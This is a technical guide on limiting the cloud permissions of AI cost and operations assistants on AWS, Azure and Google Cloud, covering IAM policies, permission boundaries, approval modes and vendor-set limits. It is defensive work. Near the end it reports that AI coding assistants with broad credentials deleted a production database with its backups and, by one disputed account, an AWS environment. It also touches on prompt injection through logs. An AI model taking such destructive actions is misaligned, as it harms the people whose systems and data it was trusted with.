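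To answer the NAT gateway question, the assistant has to read the routes but not the firewall rules, so its policy can leave out `ec2:DescribeSecurityGroups`. This is another reason not to grant `ec2:Describe*`. An intruder who controls the assistant would still learn a good deal from the routes, and companies whose networks connect to partners may want to restrict who can ask it network questions.

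### The NAT gateway investigation, call by call

The table gives the narrowest call that establishes each fact. The results are hypothetical.

| Fact | Narrowest call | Limit on the call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, account and day | `ce:GetCostAndUsage` | One billing view | 1,900 GB more a day from Tuesday |
| Gateway and hours | `cloudwatch:GetMetricData` | Account and region | One gateway, busy from 1 to 7 a.m. |
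| Source and destination | `logs:StartQuery` | One log group | `10.0.3.25` sends data to S3 |
| The machine's purpose | `ec2:DescribeInstances` | Account and region | Its name tag is `nightly-export` |
| Current route | `ec2:DescribeRouteTables` | Account and region | S3 traffic has no private route |
| Who changed it | `cloudtrail:LookupEvents` | Account and region | An engineer deleted an endpoint on Monday |
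| Size of the database | `rds:DescribeDBInstances` | One database | 2,400 GB of storage |

The billing-only assistant stops after the first row. An assistant that can also read CloudWatch metrics could tell the company which gateway and what time to check, which may be enough for an engineer to recognise the backup job.

This investigation doesn't need `ec2:DescribeVpcEndpoints`, because the missing row in the route table already shows that S3 traffic has no private route. An assistant that handles other network charges would need it, along with `ec2:DescribeNatGateways`.

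An assistant that can look up the deletion with `cloudtrail:LookupEvents` can also see up to 90 days of other changes in the region, and a policy can't limit this access to network changes. The deletion record identifies the endpoint by its ID, so to confirm that the endpoint led to S3, the assistant has to find the record of its creation, which may be more than 90 days old.

AWS calls may not show the job's schedule. If the engineer set the schedule inside the machine, the assistant would have to run a command there to read it, which is far too much access for a cost question. The name tag and the hours of traffic point clearly enough to the export, and the machine's owner can confirm it.

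Apart from the first call, which uses the billing policy, the assistant could use this policy in account `444455556666`:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ReadMachinesRoutesMetricsAndChanges",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "ec2:DescribeInstances",
        "ec2:DescribeRouteTables",
        "cloudwatch:ListMetrics",
        "cloudwatch:GetMetricData",
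        "cloudtrail:LookupEvents",
        "logs:GetQueryResults"
      ],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {"aws:RequestedRegion": "us-east-1"}
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "SearchGatewayFlowLogs",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "logs:StartQuery",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:logs:us-east-1:444455556666:log-group:example-gateway-flow-logs:*"
    },
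    {
      "Sid": "DescribeExportDatabase",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "rds:DescribeDBInstances",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:rds:us-east-1:444455556666:db:example-orders"
    }
  ]
}
```

The policy has eight actions. The documented AWS policy for FinOps Agent includes all of them except `ec2:DescribeRouteTables`.

An administrator can write the first two statements in advance. The third requires the name of the database, which nobody may know until the assistant has found the export machine. A company could add that statement during the investigation or let the assistant describe every database in the account from the start. Allowing the broader access from the start is reasonable for most companies, because the call returns no customer data and the assistant will need it for sizing checks anyway.

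### The same steps on Azure and Google Cloud

Azure and Google Cloud provide ready-made roles for these steps:

| Step | Azure role | Google Cloud role |
|---|---|---|
| Find the charge | Cost Management Reader | Billing Account Viewer |
| Read gateway metrics | Monitoring Reader | Monitoring Viewer |
| Search flow logs | Log Analytics Reader | Logs View Accessor |
| Describe the machine | Reader | Compute Viewer |
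| Read the routes | Reader | Compute Network Viewer |
| Find who changed them | Reader | Logs Viewer |
| Describe the database | Reader | Cloud SQL Viewer |

Azure's Reader role grants more access than these steps require. A company that builds its own assistant can create a custom role with only the actions the assistant needs, such as `Microsoft.Network/routeTables/read`, and assign it on the relevant resource group.

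Azure SRE Agent is less flexible. Microsoft always gives the agent the Reader, Log Analytics Reader and Monitoring Reader roles on each resource group it covers. Microsoft says customers can remove whole resource groups from the agent's scope but can't remove individual permissions. To let the agent see an application's routes but not its logs, a company has to keep the logs in a resource group the agent doesn't cover.

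Even at the "Reader" permission level, the agent also gets the Monitoring Contributor role on the whole subscription, which lets it close alerts and update monitoring settings. An administrator who selects one resource group and the "Reader" level might reasonably expect the agent to have only read access to that group.

In both clouds, the log role can expose more logs than the assistant needs. Companies on Azure often collect logs from many applications in one Log Analytics workspace, and an assistant with Log Analytics Reader on that workspace can search all of them. A separate workspace for flow logs avoids this. On Google Cloud, an administrator can create a log view that contains only flow logs and grant Logs View Accessor on that view. Logs Viewer, which the assistant needs to find out who changed a route, also covers many of the project's other logs. A second log view with only the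 records of administrative changes would give it narrower access.

Google's Compute Viewer role also lets its holder read start-up scripts, because Google stores them in the machine's metadata. A custom role with `compute.routes.list` and `compute.subnetworks.get` is enough for the route step alone. Before granting Cloud SQL Viewer, the administrator should check whether the role currently includes `cloudsql.instances.export`. That permission lets its holder copy a database to a storage bucket, which a cost assistant has no reason to do.

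## Limits above the role, and how grants grow

The eight-action policy for account `444455556666` restricts the assistant only until someone gives its role more permissions. During an urgent investigation, an engineer might attach ReadOnlyAccess to the role to get past a refused call and forget to remove it. The assistant could then read files across the whole account.

A permission limit is a rule outside the role's own policy that caps what the role can do, whatever that policy grants. If the company sets one beforehand, the engineer's shortcut does much less harm.

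### Permission limits on AWS

AWS has four kinds of policy that work this way:

| Limit | Who applies it, and to what | What it caps |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions boundary | An administrator, to one role or user | Everything that role or user can do |
| Session policy | The software that takes on the role, to one session | That temporary session |
| Service control policy (SCP) | The organisation's administrators, to an account, a group of accounts or the whole organisation | Every user and role in those accounts |
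| Resource control policy (RCP) | The same administrators, to the same targets | Access to resources in those accounts, whoever asks |

None of these grants anything. A role with a generous permissions boundary and no policy of its own can do nothing.

AWS recommends a permissions boundary on every agent role, and SCPs for actions that no agent should ever perform. Administrators can't attach an SCP to a single role, but they can write a denial that applies only to certain roles. Suppose the company creates all its assistants' roles under the path `cost-agents`. This SCP statement stops them from reading files, tables and parameters:

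```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "s3:GetObject",
    "dynamodb:Scan",
    "dynamodb:Query",
    "ssm:GetParameter*"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "ArnLike": {"aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/cost-agents/*"}
  }
}
```

The denial still applies if an account's administrator attaches ReadOnlyAccess to one of these roles. It doesn't cover assistants whose roles are outside that path, so the company also needs to control who can create roles.

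RCPs matter mainly for restricting outsiders. If a consultant's assistant tries to read one of the company's buckets from the consultant's own AWS account, the company's SCPs don't apply, because they restrict only the company's users and roles. An RCP can block the request because it applies to the bucket itself. RCPs cover only some services, including S3 and Secrets Manager.

Any of these documents can include a region condition, such as the `aws:RequestedRegion` test in the earlier policies. An SCP that limits calls to Ireland needs exceptions for Cost Explorer and Amazon Q. Region rules don't control where the model processes what it reads. AWS states that customers' SCPs don't affect where DevOps Agent sends data for processing. A company that must keep data in Europe should check AWS's routing rules for the region where it creates the agent.

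Conditions can also restrict the time and source of a call. AWS suggests `aws:SourceVpc`, which requires calls to come from an approved private network. That suits an assistant the company runs itself, but would probably block a hosted product such as FinOps Agent.

### How the limits combine

For most requests within one account, the result is:

```text
actions that the role's policies allow
  AND the permissions boundary allows
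  AND the session policy allows
  AND the SCPs allow
minus anything that any applicable policy denies
```

In set terms, this is the intersection of the allowed actions minus every explicit deny. If a limit is absent, AWS skips that line.

Suppose the engineer has attached ReadOnlyAccess to the investigation role. The role's permissions boundary allows `ec2:Describe*`, `rds:Describe*`, `logs:*` and `s3:Get*`. For the NAT gateway question, the company's software adds a session policy that leaves out the database calls. The SCP allows everything except opening files and making calls outside Northern Virginia.

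| Request | Role's policies allow? | Boundary allows? | Session policy allows? | SCP denies? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List route tables in Northern Virginia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| List route tables in Ireland | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Open the nightly export | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Describe a database | Yes | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Read a DynamoDB table | Yes | No | No | No | Refused |
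| Delete a log group | No | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

The last row shows why a boundary can be fairly loose. `logs:*` includes deletion, but the role's own policies don't grant it, so the assistant can't delete anything.

If a resource policy, such as a bucket's, grants access directly to a role's session, AWS permits the request even though the boundary and session policy don't mention it. An explicit deny still blocks the request, so denials are the safer way to protect particular data.

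### Why the management account needs extra care

AWS doesn't apply SCPs to the management account, or RCPs to the resources in it. If the role in the table were in that account, requests like the two that the SCP blocked would succeed. The company's rule against agents opening files would still be in its list of SCPs, but it wouldn't restrict the assistant that can see the most billing data.

A permissions boundary works in the management account, but anyone who can edit roles there can remove it, and no SCP can stop them. In a member account, an SCP can forbid everyone except a central team from removing the boundary or changing the agent's policies.

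This is another strong reason to put a cost assistant in the FinOps member account. SCPs apply there even if the company makes that account an administrator for services such as Cost Optimization Hub. If the assistant has to analyse commitments from the management account, its role should have a short list of billing actions, a permissions boundary with the same list, and explicit denials for anything the company would normally block with an SCP.

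### Azure and Google Cloud counterparts

Azure has no direct equivalent of a permissions boundary. Its role assignments add up, so an assistant with Reader on a resource group and a more powerful role on the subscription has the permissions of both. Azure Policy mainly controls what people can create or change, so it won't stop an assistant from reading logs. Azure has deny assignments, but customers can't create them directly for this purpose. The main limit is therefore the scope of each role assignment.

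Google Cloud is closer to AWS in that an administrator can attach a deny policy to an organisation, folder or project that overrides any role granted below. Deny policies don't support every permission, so administrators should check that they cover the ones they want to deny. Principal access boundary policies limit which projects, folders or organisations a principal can reach, but not which actions it can perform there.

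### DevOps Agent's own limits

A vendor can also set its own limits on its agent's access. AWS says DevOps Agent enforces internal access controls even if a customer gives its role broader permissions. In May 2026, AWS documented these controls as a session policy, which works like the one in the table except that AWS writes it. The policy allows some permissions by default. Customers can opt in to others by adding them to the agent's role, and the rest remain blocked.

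AWS similarly restricts the code that the agent writes and runs in its sandbox, an isolated environment for investigations. The sandbox's calls go through a proxy that permits only read operations.

These limits protect customers who grant too much, but customers can't edit them. AWS (2026) tells customers that "IAM policies are the only way to truly limit" which services and resources the agent can access. (IAM, Identity and Access Management, is AWS's permission system.)

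The opt-in list shows how quickly a vendor's limit can move. Takayama (2026), in *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*, a post on the blog of the Japanese cloud company Classmethod, compared AWS's lists from late June and late July. The June list had five services:

- Athena, which runs database-style queries on files in S3
- S3 itself
- Glue, which holds the catalogue of tables that Athena uses
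- KMS, AWS's encryption key service
- Direct Connect, which provides dedicated lines between a company's offices and AWS

By the end of July, the list had eight entries. AWS had added CloudWatch Logs, DynamoDB, AWS Support and Systems Manager, and had removed Direct Connect because its read calls were now on by default. The new entries mostly let the agent read content. For example, `dynamodb:Scan` let it read whole tables, and `support:DescribeCommunications` let it read a company's correspondence with AWS support staff.

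That list was soon out of date. On 5 August, AWS extended the opt-in range to every action in ReadOnlyAccess, plus `kms:Decrypt` and the two actions that start and stop Athena queries. AWS also keeps revising ReadOnlyAccess. It published version 185 on 18 May and had reached version 188 by 21 July.

An old grant can therefore become more powerful. Suppose an administrator attached ReadOnlyAccess to DevOps Agent's role in June. AWS's session policy would have blocked many of the content reads that ReadOnlyAccess allows. When AWS widened the session policy in August, those reads would probably have started to work, although nobody at the company had changed anything.

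### An Athena query with administrator permissions

Takayama also tested what the agent could do when its role allowed everything. He set up an Athena table of CloudTrail logs, attached AWS's AdministratorAccess policy to the agent's role, and asked the agent in chat to count recent events.

The agent listed the databases and tables, looked up where Athena would store the result, and started the query. Athena ran for about 68.5 seconds and scanned about 6.25 GB. It then failed with an access error when it tried to write the result file to S3, so the agent never received the count.

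AdministratorAccess includes `s3:PutObject`, the permission to write the file, so the role's own policy probably wasn't the obstacle. The most likely cause is AWS's session policy, since `s3:PutObject` wasn't on the opt-in list. But a rule on the bucket or its encryption key could produce the same refusal, and Athena's error message mentioned both possibilities. Running the same query from an ordinary role with AdministratorAccess would help settle this. If it succeeded, the cause would almost certainly be on the agent's side.

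Administrator permissions on the role didn't guarantee the agent a working query on that day in that account. One test can't establish that AWS blocks every write or that Athena never works with DevOps Agent. AWS had announced on 1 June that the agent uses Athena for very large log files when an ordinary log search times out, so some queries presumably return results.

A later test gives clearer evidence of the mechanism. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) asked the agent to change a firewall rule. The role allowed the change, but the agent blocked it. The session policy shown in the AWS console didn't include that action.

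The Athena test also shows that a limit can change. In Takayama's June test, the agent couldn't look up Glue's databases or tables, but in July it could. He attributes this to the Glue permissions AWS added to the agent's managed policy between the two tests. Since AdministratorAccess already covered those calls in July, AWS had probably widened its session policy too.

### Nine versions in fourteen weeks

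That managed policy is AIDevOpsAgentAccessPolicy, which AWS provides for DevOps Agent's investigation role. When a customer activates the agent through AWS Support, AWS attaches it automatically. Takayama compiled its history:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | 26 March | Initial version |
| v2 | 23 April | Wildcards for Performance Insights reads; service quotas |
| v3 | 7 May | `ce:Get*` in place of two Cost Explorer actions for anomaly monitors and alerts |
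| v4 | 11 May | No change |
| v5 | 1 June | Security Hub findings; resources affected by AWS service problems |
| v6 | 6 June | Seven actions for reading the agent's stored assets, such as its instructions; `resiliencehub:Get*` |
| v7 | 24 June | More security findings, `logs:GetLogEvents`, `budgets:ViewBudget`, `iam:ListUsers`, `ssm:GetCommandInvocation` and others; a separate statement for write actions |
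| v8 | 26 June | Data Exports and Cost and Usage Reports; certificates; 14 Glue actions, five for Bedrock models and three for EC2 capacity |
| v9 | 2 July | Nine Direct Connect actions; two more for Glue; two for S3 settings; API Gateway domain names |

Version 9 was still current on 31 July. Earlier versions had appeared about every eleven days, so administrators should expect more and check the default version in their own account.

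The change of 7 May matters most for billing data. `ce:Get*` covers `ce:GetCostAndUsage`, so a role an administrator approved for investigating outages could now also read costs, provided AWS's session policy allowed it too. In the management account, that would include the whole organisation's costs.

Some additions expose content. `ssm:GetCommandInvocation` returns the output of a command that someone ran on a machine, which might contain a password. The policy already allowed access to content before June, since the May copy in AWS's guide includes log searches and `ssm:GetParameters`, which returns the values of named parameters. AWS later listed the singular `ssm:GetParameter` as opt-in, although the plural action returns the same kind of data. A company that doesn't want the agent to read parameters should deny both.

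Customers receive these changes because a role refers to a managed policy by its ARN, and AWS checks the policy's default version each time the role makes a request. When AWS publishes a new default, every role that uses the policy gets the new permissions, usually within minutes. AWS didn't announce versions 5 to 9 in its change log for DevOps Agent. It did use the log to announce an October addition to the policy for people who use the agent's web application, and told customers, "You don't need to change your policies to get these permissions."

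Customers receive updates to AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) in the same way. This policy lets the agent change infrastructure, and its second version, dated 19 August, allows almost every action outside identity and organisation management.

### Managed or customer-written policies

A managed policy keeps the agent working as AWS adds features. When AWS gave DevOps Agent access to Direct Connect, customers with the managed policy got that access immediately. A company with its own policy had to notice the change and add the actions before the agent could investigate its Direct Connect connections.

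Customer-written policies can also stop working when AWS changes its requirements. Since 10 August 2026, administrators have needed `iam:PassRole` to connect another AWS account to DevOps Agent, and AWS warned those with least-privilege policies to add it. In September, AWS began requiring permission on the agent itself for several calls that had needed permission only on one of its connections. Both changes affected administrators' policies, but a narrow policy on the agent's own role carries the same risk.

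Managed policies still require some maintenance. When DevOps Agent became generally available, AWS told preview customers to detach the old managed policy and attach its replacement by hand.

A customer-written policy is usually better for a cost assistant because the job is narrow, so the list of actions is short and rarely needs to change. Somebody can also find a missing permission from the refused call it causes, whereas an unnecessary one may go unnoticed until someone misuses it.

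The choice is harder for a general investigator such as DevOps Agent, which may need to look at almost any service. A company can keep the managed policy and set a permissions boundary that lists the services and read actions the company accepts. Permissions that AWS adds to the policy then take effect only if the boundary also allows them. A list of denials is easier to write, but it won't cover a new action that reads content if AWS adds one later.

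### How to pin a copy and review changes

To pin a policy, an administrator saves one version and uses a copy that only the company can edit. These commands show the current version and save v9:

```bash
POLICY=arn:aws:iam::aws:policy/AIDevOpsAgentAccessPolicy

aws iam get-policy --policy-arn "$POLICY" \
  --query Policy.DefaultVersionId

aws iam get-policy-version --policy-arn "$POLICY" \
  --version-id v9 --query PolicyVersion.Document \
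  > devops-agent-v9.json
```

According to AWS's *PolicyVersion*, `aws iam list-policy-versions` lists the available versions and their dates but not their text. The company should keep the saved file with its other code so that reviewers can see who changed it and why.

The full policy won't fit in a single customer-managed policy, which IAM normally limits to 6,144 characters, not counting spaces. The administrator can split it across several policies or, better, remove the services the company doesn't use. Records of the agent's past calls can help identify them. A permissions boundary has the same size limit, and a role can have only one boundary, so it has to be short or rely on wildcards.

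After attaching the copy, the administrator must detach the AWS-managed policy. If both stay attached, the role has the permissions of both, so the copy restricts nothing.

A scheduled job can check AWS's default version each week and open a ticket when it changes. The reviewer then compares the two documents and classifies each new action by what it can return. Wildcards can make a large expansion look minor. In v3, for example, one short line replaced two Cost Explorer lines from v2, and the new line allows dozens of calls. The job should expand each wildcard before the comparison, using the action lists that AWS publishes.

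A pinned copy of a policy can also come to allow more if it uses wildcards, so only a policy that names each action stays fixed. If AWS adds a new Cost Explorer call whose name begins with "Get", a policy with `ce:Get*` allows it immediately, even though the saved file hasn't changed.

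## Letting the assistant change infrastructure

A single call to `ec2:CreateVpcEndpoint` would restore the private route to S3 and end the NAT gateway charge, but none of the assistant's policies so far allows it. A company that wants help with the repair has to decide how much of it the assistant should do.

| Arrangement | In the NAT gateway example | Access the assistant needs beyond reading |
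|---|---|---|
| Recommend | The assistant advises the network team to recreate the endpoint | None |
| Prepare | It writes the change as code for an engineer to review and deploy | Permission to propose changes in a code repository |
| Run after approval | It creates the endpoint once somebody agrees | `ec2:CreateVpcEndpoint`, ideally for that one session |
| Run under a standing rule | It recreates a missing S3 endpoint without asking | The same permission, permanently |

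Companies often underrate the second arrangement. In an AWS walkthrough, Kiro, AWS's coding assistant, receives DevOps Agent's proposed fix, edits the infrastructure code, and opens a pull request (a proposed change for colleagues to review). A developer approves it, and the company's usual deployment system makes the change. Neither AI tool needs permission to alter production, and the reviewer sees the exact code that will run.

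The walkthrough lets Kiro run shell commands without asking. Kiro could therefore make any AWS call the build job's role allows, so that role shouldn't be able to change production either.

### How DevOps Agent gained write access

In a copy of its security page from 14 June 2026, AWS said that DevOps Agent's tools couldn't alter resources, apart from opening tickets and support cases. It listed this as a safeguard against prompt injection. Nine days later, AWS created AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy, which allowed ten changing actions on every resource. Most of the ten have a plausible use in cutting costs, but they can do other things too:

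| Action | Possible saving | What else it can do |
|---|---|---|
| `rds:ModifyDBInstance` | Move a database to a smaller server | Change the administrator password or turn off backups |
| `cloudformation:UpdateStack` | Apply a template with smaller machines | Replace or delete anything else in the template |
| `autoscaling:UpdateAutoScalingGroup` | Lower the maximum number of machines | Reduce the group to zero and take the application offline |
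| `ec2:ModifyInstanceAttribute` | Change a stopped machine's size | Replace its start-up script |
| `lambda:UpdateFunctionConfiguration` | Reduce a function's memory | Overwrite its environment variables |
| `ec2:CreateTags` | Label a machine with its owner | Change a tag that an access rule relies on |

The other four change container services, load-balancer settings, alarms and log metrics.

`rds:ModifyDBInstance` deserves the most caution. It can turn off automatic backups, which also deletes the existing ones. It can also set a new administrator password. Whoever sets it can then log in and read every table if they can reach the database over the network, and the same call can change the network settings. Granting this one write permission could therefore expose the data even if the company has withheld every permission to read it.

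The risk of granting an assistant `cloudformation:UpdateStack` depends on whether the company's stacks have service roles. A stack is a group of resources that CloudFormation, an AWS service, creates from one template. Normally CloudFormation changes a stack with the caller's permissions, so an assistant that can't delete a database directly can't delete it through CloudFormation either. But if the stack has a service role, CloudFormation uses that role's permissions instead. An assistant with `cloudformation:UpdateStack` and little else could then delete the database by submitting a template without it.

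AWS replaced the ten-action version after eight weeks. The new policy, dated 19 August, allows every action except those of nine services for accounts, identities and credentials. It then adds back eight actions from those services, such as listing roles. Read literally, the policy now lets its holder delete databases, open files in S3 and buy a three-year Savings Plan. AWS launched directed actions, the feature that uses the policy, on 25 August.

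### Operator approval at AWS

An administrator who wants DevOps Agent to make changes has to turn the feature on and register a second role, the elevated role, for each account. The investigation role stays as it was. Takayama tested the feature three days after its launch, and his account, together with the AWS guide he quotes, gives the sequence:

1. The user asks the agent to carry out a change, and the agent pauses and displays an approval request.
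2. If the user approves, AWS issues temporary credentials for the elevated role.
3. A session policy limits those credentials to the approved operation and resources. AWS builds it only from a list of actions that it supports for this purpose.
4. The agent makes the call, and the next change needs a new approval.

The firewall change that the agent refused in this test wasn't on AWS's list. In a second scenario, a NAT gateway route was broken, and the agent asked to run `CreateRoute`. Takayama approved, the route appeared in the console, and the demonstration application recovered.

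According to the guide, some operations stay blocked even if the role allows them and the operator approves. The agent won't delete resources, alter permissions boundaries, or do anything that involves passing a role to a service. It may explain how to do the job by hand instead.

These restrictions make the elevated role much less dangerous than it would be with its policy alone. But AWS controls the list of supported actions and can extend it, as it extended the agent's reading limits in August. The managed policy already permits almost any action AWS might add. If a company writes its own policy for the elevated role instead, any operation outside that policy fails, even if somebody approves it.

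Administrators should check what each approval option allows before an outage. AWS's *ApprovalAction* describes how the paused agent receives the user's decision, and its example button labels include "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader". The page doesn't define what the broader option covers, and an operator who is tired of prompts during an outage may well choose it.

Companies should also test who can approve the agent's changes. The approval request arrives through `SendMessage`, which also carries chat, so people who can chat with the agent may be able to approve its changes. Even before directed actions existed, the sample operator policy in AWS's *DevOps Agent IAM permissions* let the same person instruct the agent and approve its mitigation plans. A company that requires a second person to approve changes can't assume that DevOps Agent enforces this rule. Pull requests are safer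 for such a company because most code repositories can stop authors from approving their own changes.

### Narrower write permissions

AWS's policy language can restrict the NAT gateway repair quite tightly. This policy for the elevated role lets the assistant create an endpoint in one network, attach it to one route table, and connect it only to S3:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
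    {
      "Sid": "UseOneNetworkAndRouteTable",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ec2:CreateVpcEndpoint",
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:ec2:us-east-1:444455556666:vpc/vpc-EXAMPLE",
        "arn:aws:ec2:us-east-1:444455556666:route-table/rtb-EXAMPLE"
      ]
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ConnectOnlyToS3",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ec2:CreateVpcEndpoint",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:us-east-1:444455556666:vpc-endpoint/*",
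      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "ec2:VpceServiceName": "com.amazonaws.us-east-1.s3"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The second statement ends in an asterisk because the endpoint has no ID until AWS creates it. If the assistant misdiagnoses the problem, the worst likely result is an unneeded private route to S3, which an engineer can delete.

`rds:ModifyDBInstance` is harder to narrow. An administrator can replace `"Resource": "*"` with the ARN of one database, which protects the others. But the assistant could still change that database's password as well as its server size, because the ARN doesn't limit which settings it can modify.

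A small program can close that gap. Suppose the company writes a Lambda function that moves the `example-orders` database between two approved server sizes. The function's own role has permission to modify the database, and the assistant gets only this:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "lambda:InvokeFunction",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:lambda:us-east-1:444455556666:function:resize-example-orders"
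}
```

The assistant can now choose only the size. The function can also block changes during business hours, since moving a database to another server size interrupts it. Somebody has to write and maintain the code, so this is worthwhile mainly for changes a company makes often. The assistant must not be able to edit the function, or it could rewrite the restrictions.

### Permission levels and run modes in Azure SRE Agent

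Microsoft's SRE Agent has one setting for what it can change and another for whether it needs approval first. The permission level is Reader by default, and an administrator can raise it to Privileged, which adds contributor roles for the kinds of resource in the agent's resource groups. The run mode controls approval. In Review mode the agent proposes a change and waits for approval, while in Autonomous mode it makes the change and reports it afterwards.

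When the agent wants to change something, the two settings combine like this:

| | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reader level | Asks for approval, then asks to borrow an administrator's permissions | Asks to borrow an administrator's permissions |
| Privileged level | Asks for approval, then acts | Acts without asking |

The Reader row has an exception, because every agent already has the Monitoring Contributor role on the whole subscription. In Autonomous mode, an agent that an administrator set up as read-only could therefore close a genuine alert about an application outside its resource groups without asking anyone.

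Azure's agent can also make a wider range of changes than AWS's. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* says the agent can run any action available in Azure's command-line tool. Unlike AWS, Microsoft doesn't describe a short list of supported changes, so the main limit is the roles assigned to the agent's identity, and Contributor roles usually allow deletion.

Four user roles determine what people can do with the agent, according to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*:

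| User role | Main abilities | Can approve changes? |
|---|---|---|
| SRE Agent Reader | Read conversations and incidents | No |
| SRE Agent Standard User | Chat, request changes, create scheduled tasks | No |
| SRE Agent Author | Create custom agents and response plans | No |
| SRE Agent Administrator | Everything above, plus managing the agent | Yes |

A junior engineer can ask the agent to restart a service, but an administrator has to approve the restart, so requesting and approving are separate duties. Whoever creates the agent automatically becomes an administrator.

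Autonomous mode removes the separation, and Microsoft has made that mode easier to reach. In a March 2026 copy of Microsoft's *Run modes*, response plans, which tell the agent how to handle incidents, started in Review mode. A global setting, also Review by default, limited the autonomy of every plan and task. By late October, *Run Modes* listed Autonomous as the default for response plans and described the global setting as a fallback for plans and tasks without their own mode. Scheduled tasks defaulted to Autonomous in both versions.

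An Author can't approve a restart, but can write a response plan that lets a Privileged agent restart the service without anyone's approval. Microsoft stops Standard Users from creating tasks through its API with more autonomy than the global setting allows, but checks this only at creation. If an administrator later changes the global setting to Review, existing autonomous tasks stay autonomous. The administrator has to open each plan and task and change its mode.

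Two other controls are weaker than they look. According to Microsoft's *Tool access policies*, a company can deny particular tools, but a hook (a customer-written check that runs around a tool call) can override even a global denial. Only administrators can create hooks, and Azure logs each override. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, an agent that borrows an administrator's permissions during a deep investigation can reuse them for every operation in that investigation, so one approval click may cover many changes.

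Microsoft recommends running cost reports, among other jobs, autonomously. This is sensible for an agent that only reads data and writes reports, but such an agent doesn't need the Privileged level. A company can leave it at Reader and let it work unattended if the company accepts the Monitoring Contributor exception.

### Fixed rules for routine savings

Much of the routine work in cutting cloud costs involves repeating a few changes, such as deleting disks that no machine uses. AWS Compute Optimizer can delete these disks without a language model. As AWS explains, customers set rules that include or exclude disks by tag or region, and Compute Optimizer takes a snapshot of each matching disk before deleting it. Customers can start by approving each clean-up with one click.

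The snapshot makes a mistaken deletion easy to reverse. An unused 500 GB disk of AWS's standard type costs about $40 a month in Northern Virginia. A snapshot of it costs at most $25, and less if the disk was partly empty, so the company saves at least $15 a month while it waits to see whether anyone needs the disk. But a restored disk has a new ID, so an engineer may have to update scripts that refer to the old one.

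A rule does the same thing every time, so a company can test it on a few disks before applying it to thousands. Text hidden in a log file can't make it delete something else. The assistant can still find disks to delete and suggest rules, which requires only read access. It shouldn't be able to edit the rules, since a changed rule could delete disks just as a direct call could.

AWS Budgets rules work in a similar way. When a company overspends, they can stop machines or block the creation of new ones, and the company can require approval before they act.

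Rules don't help with unusual problems. Nobody at the example company would have written a rule for a deleted S3 endpoint before the deletion caused a large bill. A mistake in a rule also affects every resource the rule matches. An unattached disk might hold the only copy of last year's accounts, so a company needs a tag that exempts resources from its rules, and its staff need to know about the tag.

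### Two incidents with broad credentials

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had been involved in a 13-hour interruption of an AWS system in December 2025. The newspaper's sources inside Amazon said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

Amazon disputed this in *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI* (2026). It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, in one region, and was caused by a misconfigured role, a user error that could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. Amazon also said it had since introduced mandatory peer review for production access.

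The two accounts differ on how much blame the AI tool deserves, but both describe an engineer whose access was too broad. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake with that role, which is a good reason to narrow it, whoever uses it. According to Amazon, Kiro normally requests approval before it acts, so having an approval feature wasn't enough to prevent the interruption.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, described the second case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026). To save a few dollars a month, he was adding a second website to the platform's existing AWS setup, using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to run Terraform. Terraform creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a record of the ones it manages. When duplicate resources appeared, he asked the assistant to clean them up. It loaded an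 old Terraform record that also covered the course platform, then ran `terraform destroy`, which deleted the platform's production database.

The command deleted the platform's production database and its automatic backups. AWS support restored the data about a day later. Grigorev blamed himself for relying too heavily on the assistant. Afterwards he turned on deletion protection, kept backups outside Terraform's control, and began reviewing and running every Terraform change himself.

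Grigorev bore the loss and gives a first-hand account, so there is little reason to doubt its outline. A role that could create the new website's resources but not delete databases would have stopped the command from destroying the data. It would also have stopped Grigorev from deleting databases himself, which is why people who work alone rarely set up such roles.

### How carefully people review requests

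Vendors present human approval as the main reason a broad write role is acceptable. Approval works only if the person approving reads the request, understands it and is willing to refuse.

Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most requests from a coding assistant are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But people who approve almost every request get little practice at noticing one they should refuse, and Anthropic cited approval fatigue as a reason for building an automatic alternative.

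*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it. Cloud engineers presumably do better, because they know more about their systems than phone users do and have more to lose. But they also approve changes during outages at three in the morning, when they may be less careful.

Microsoft's advice for moving from Review to Autonomous mode has the same problem. The advice is to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then automate the ones that administrators always approve. A perfect approval record is decent evidence that the agent handles a case well, but only if the administrators checked each proposal instead of just clicking through. A company could test this by occasionally including a proposal that is deliberately wrong but harmless and counting how many people reject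 it.

Approval also doesn't help when the approver lacks the knowledge to judge the request. A request to delete an "unused" database looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know that a quarterly report depends on it. The request to create an S3 endpoint is easier to judge, because the approver can see that the row is missing from the route table.

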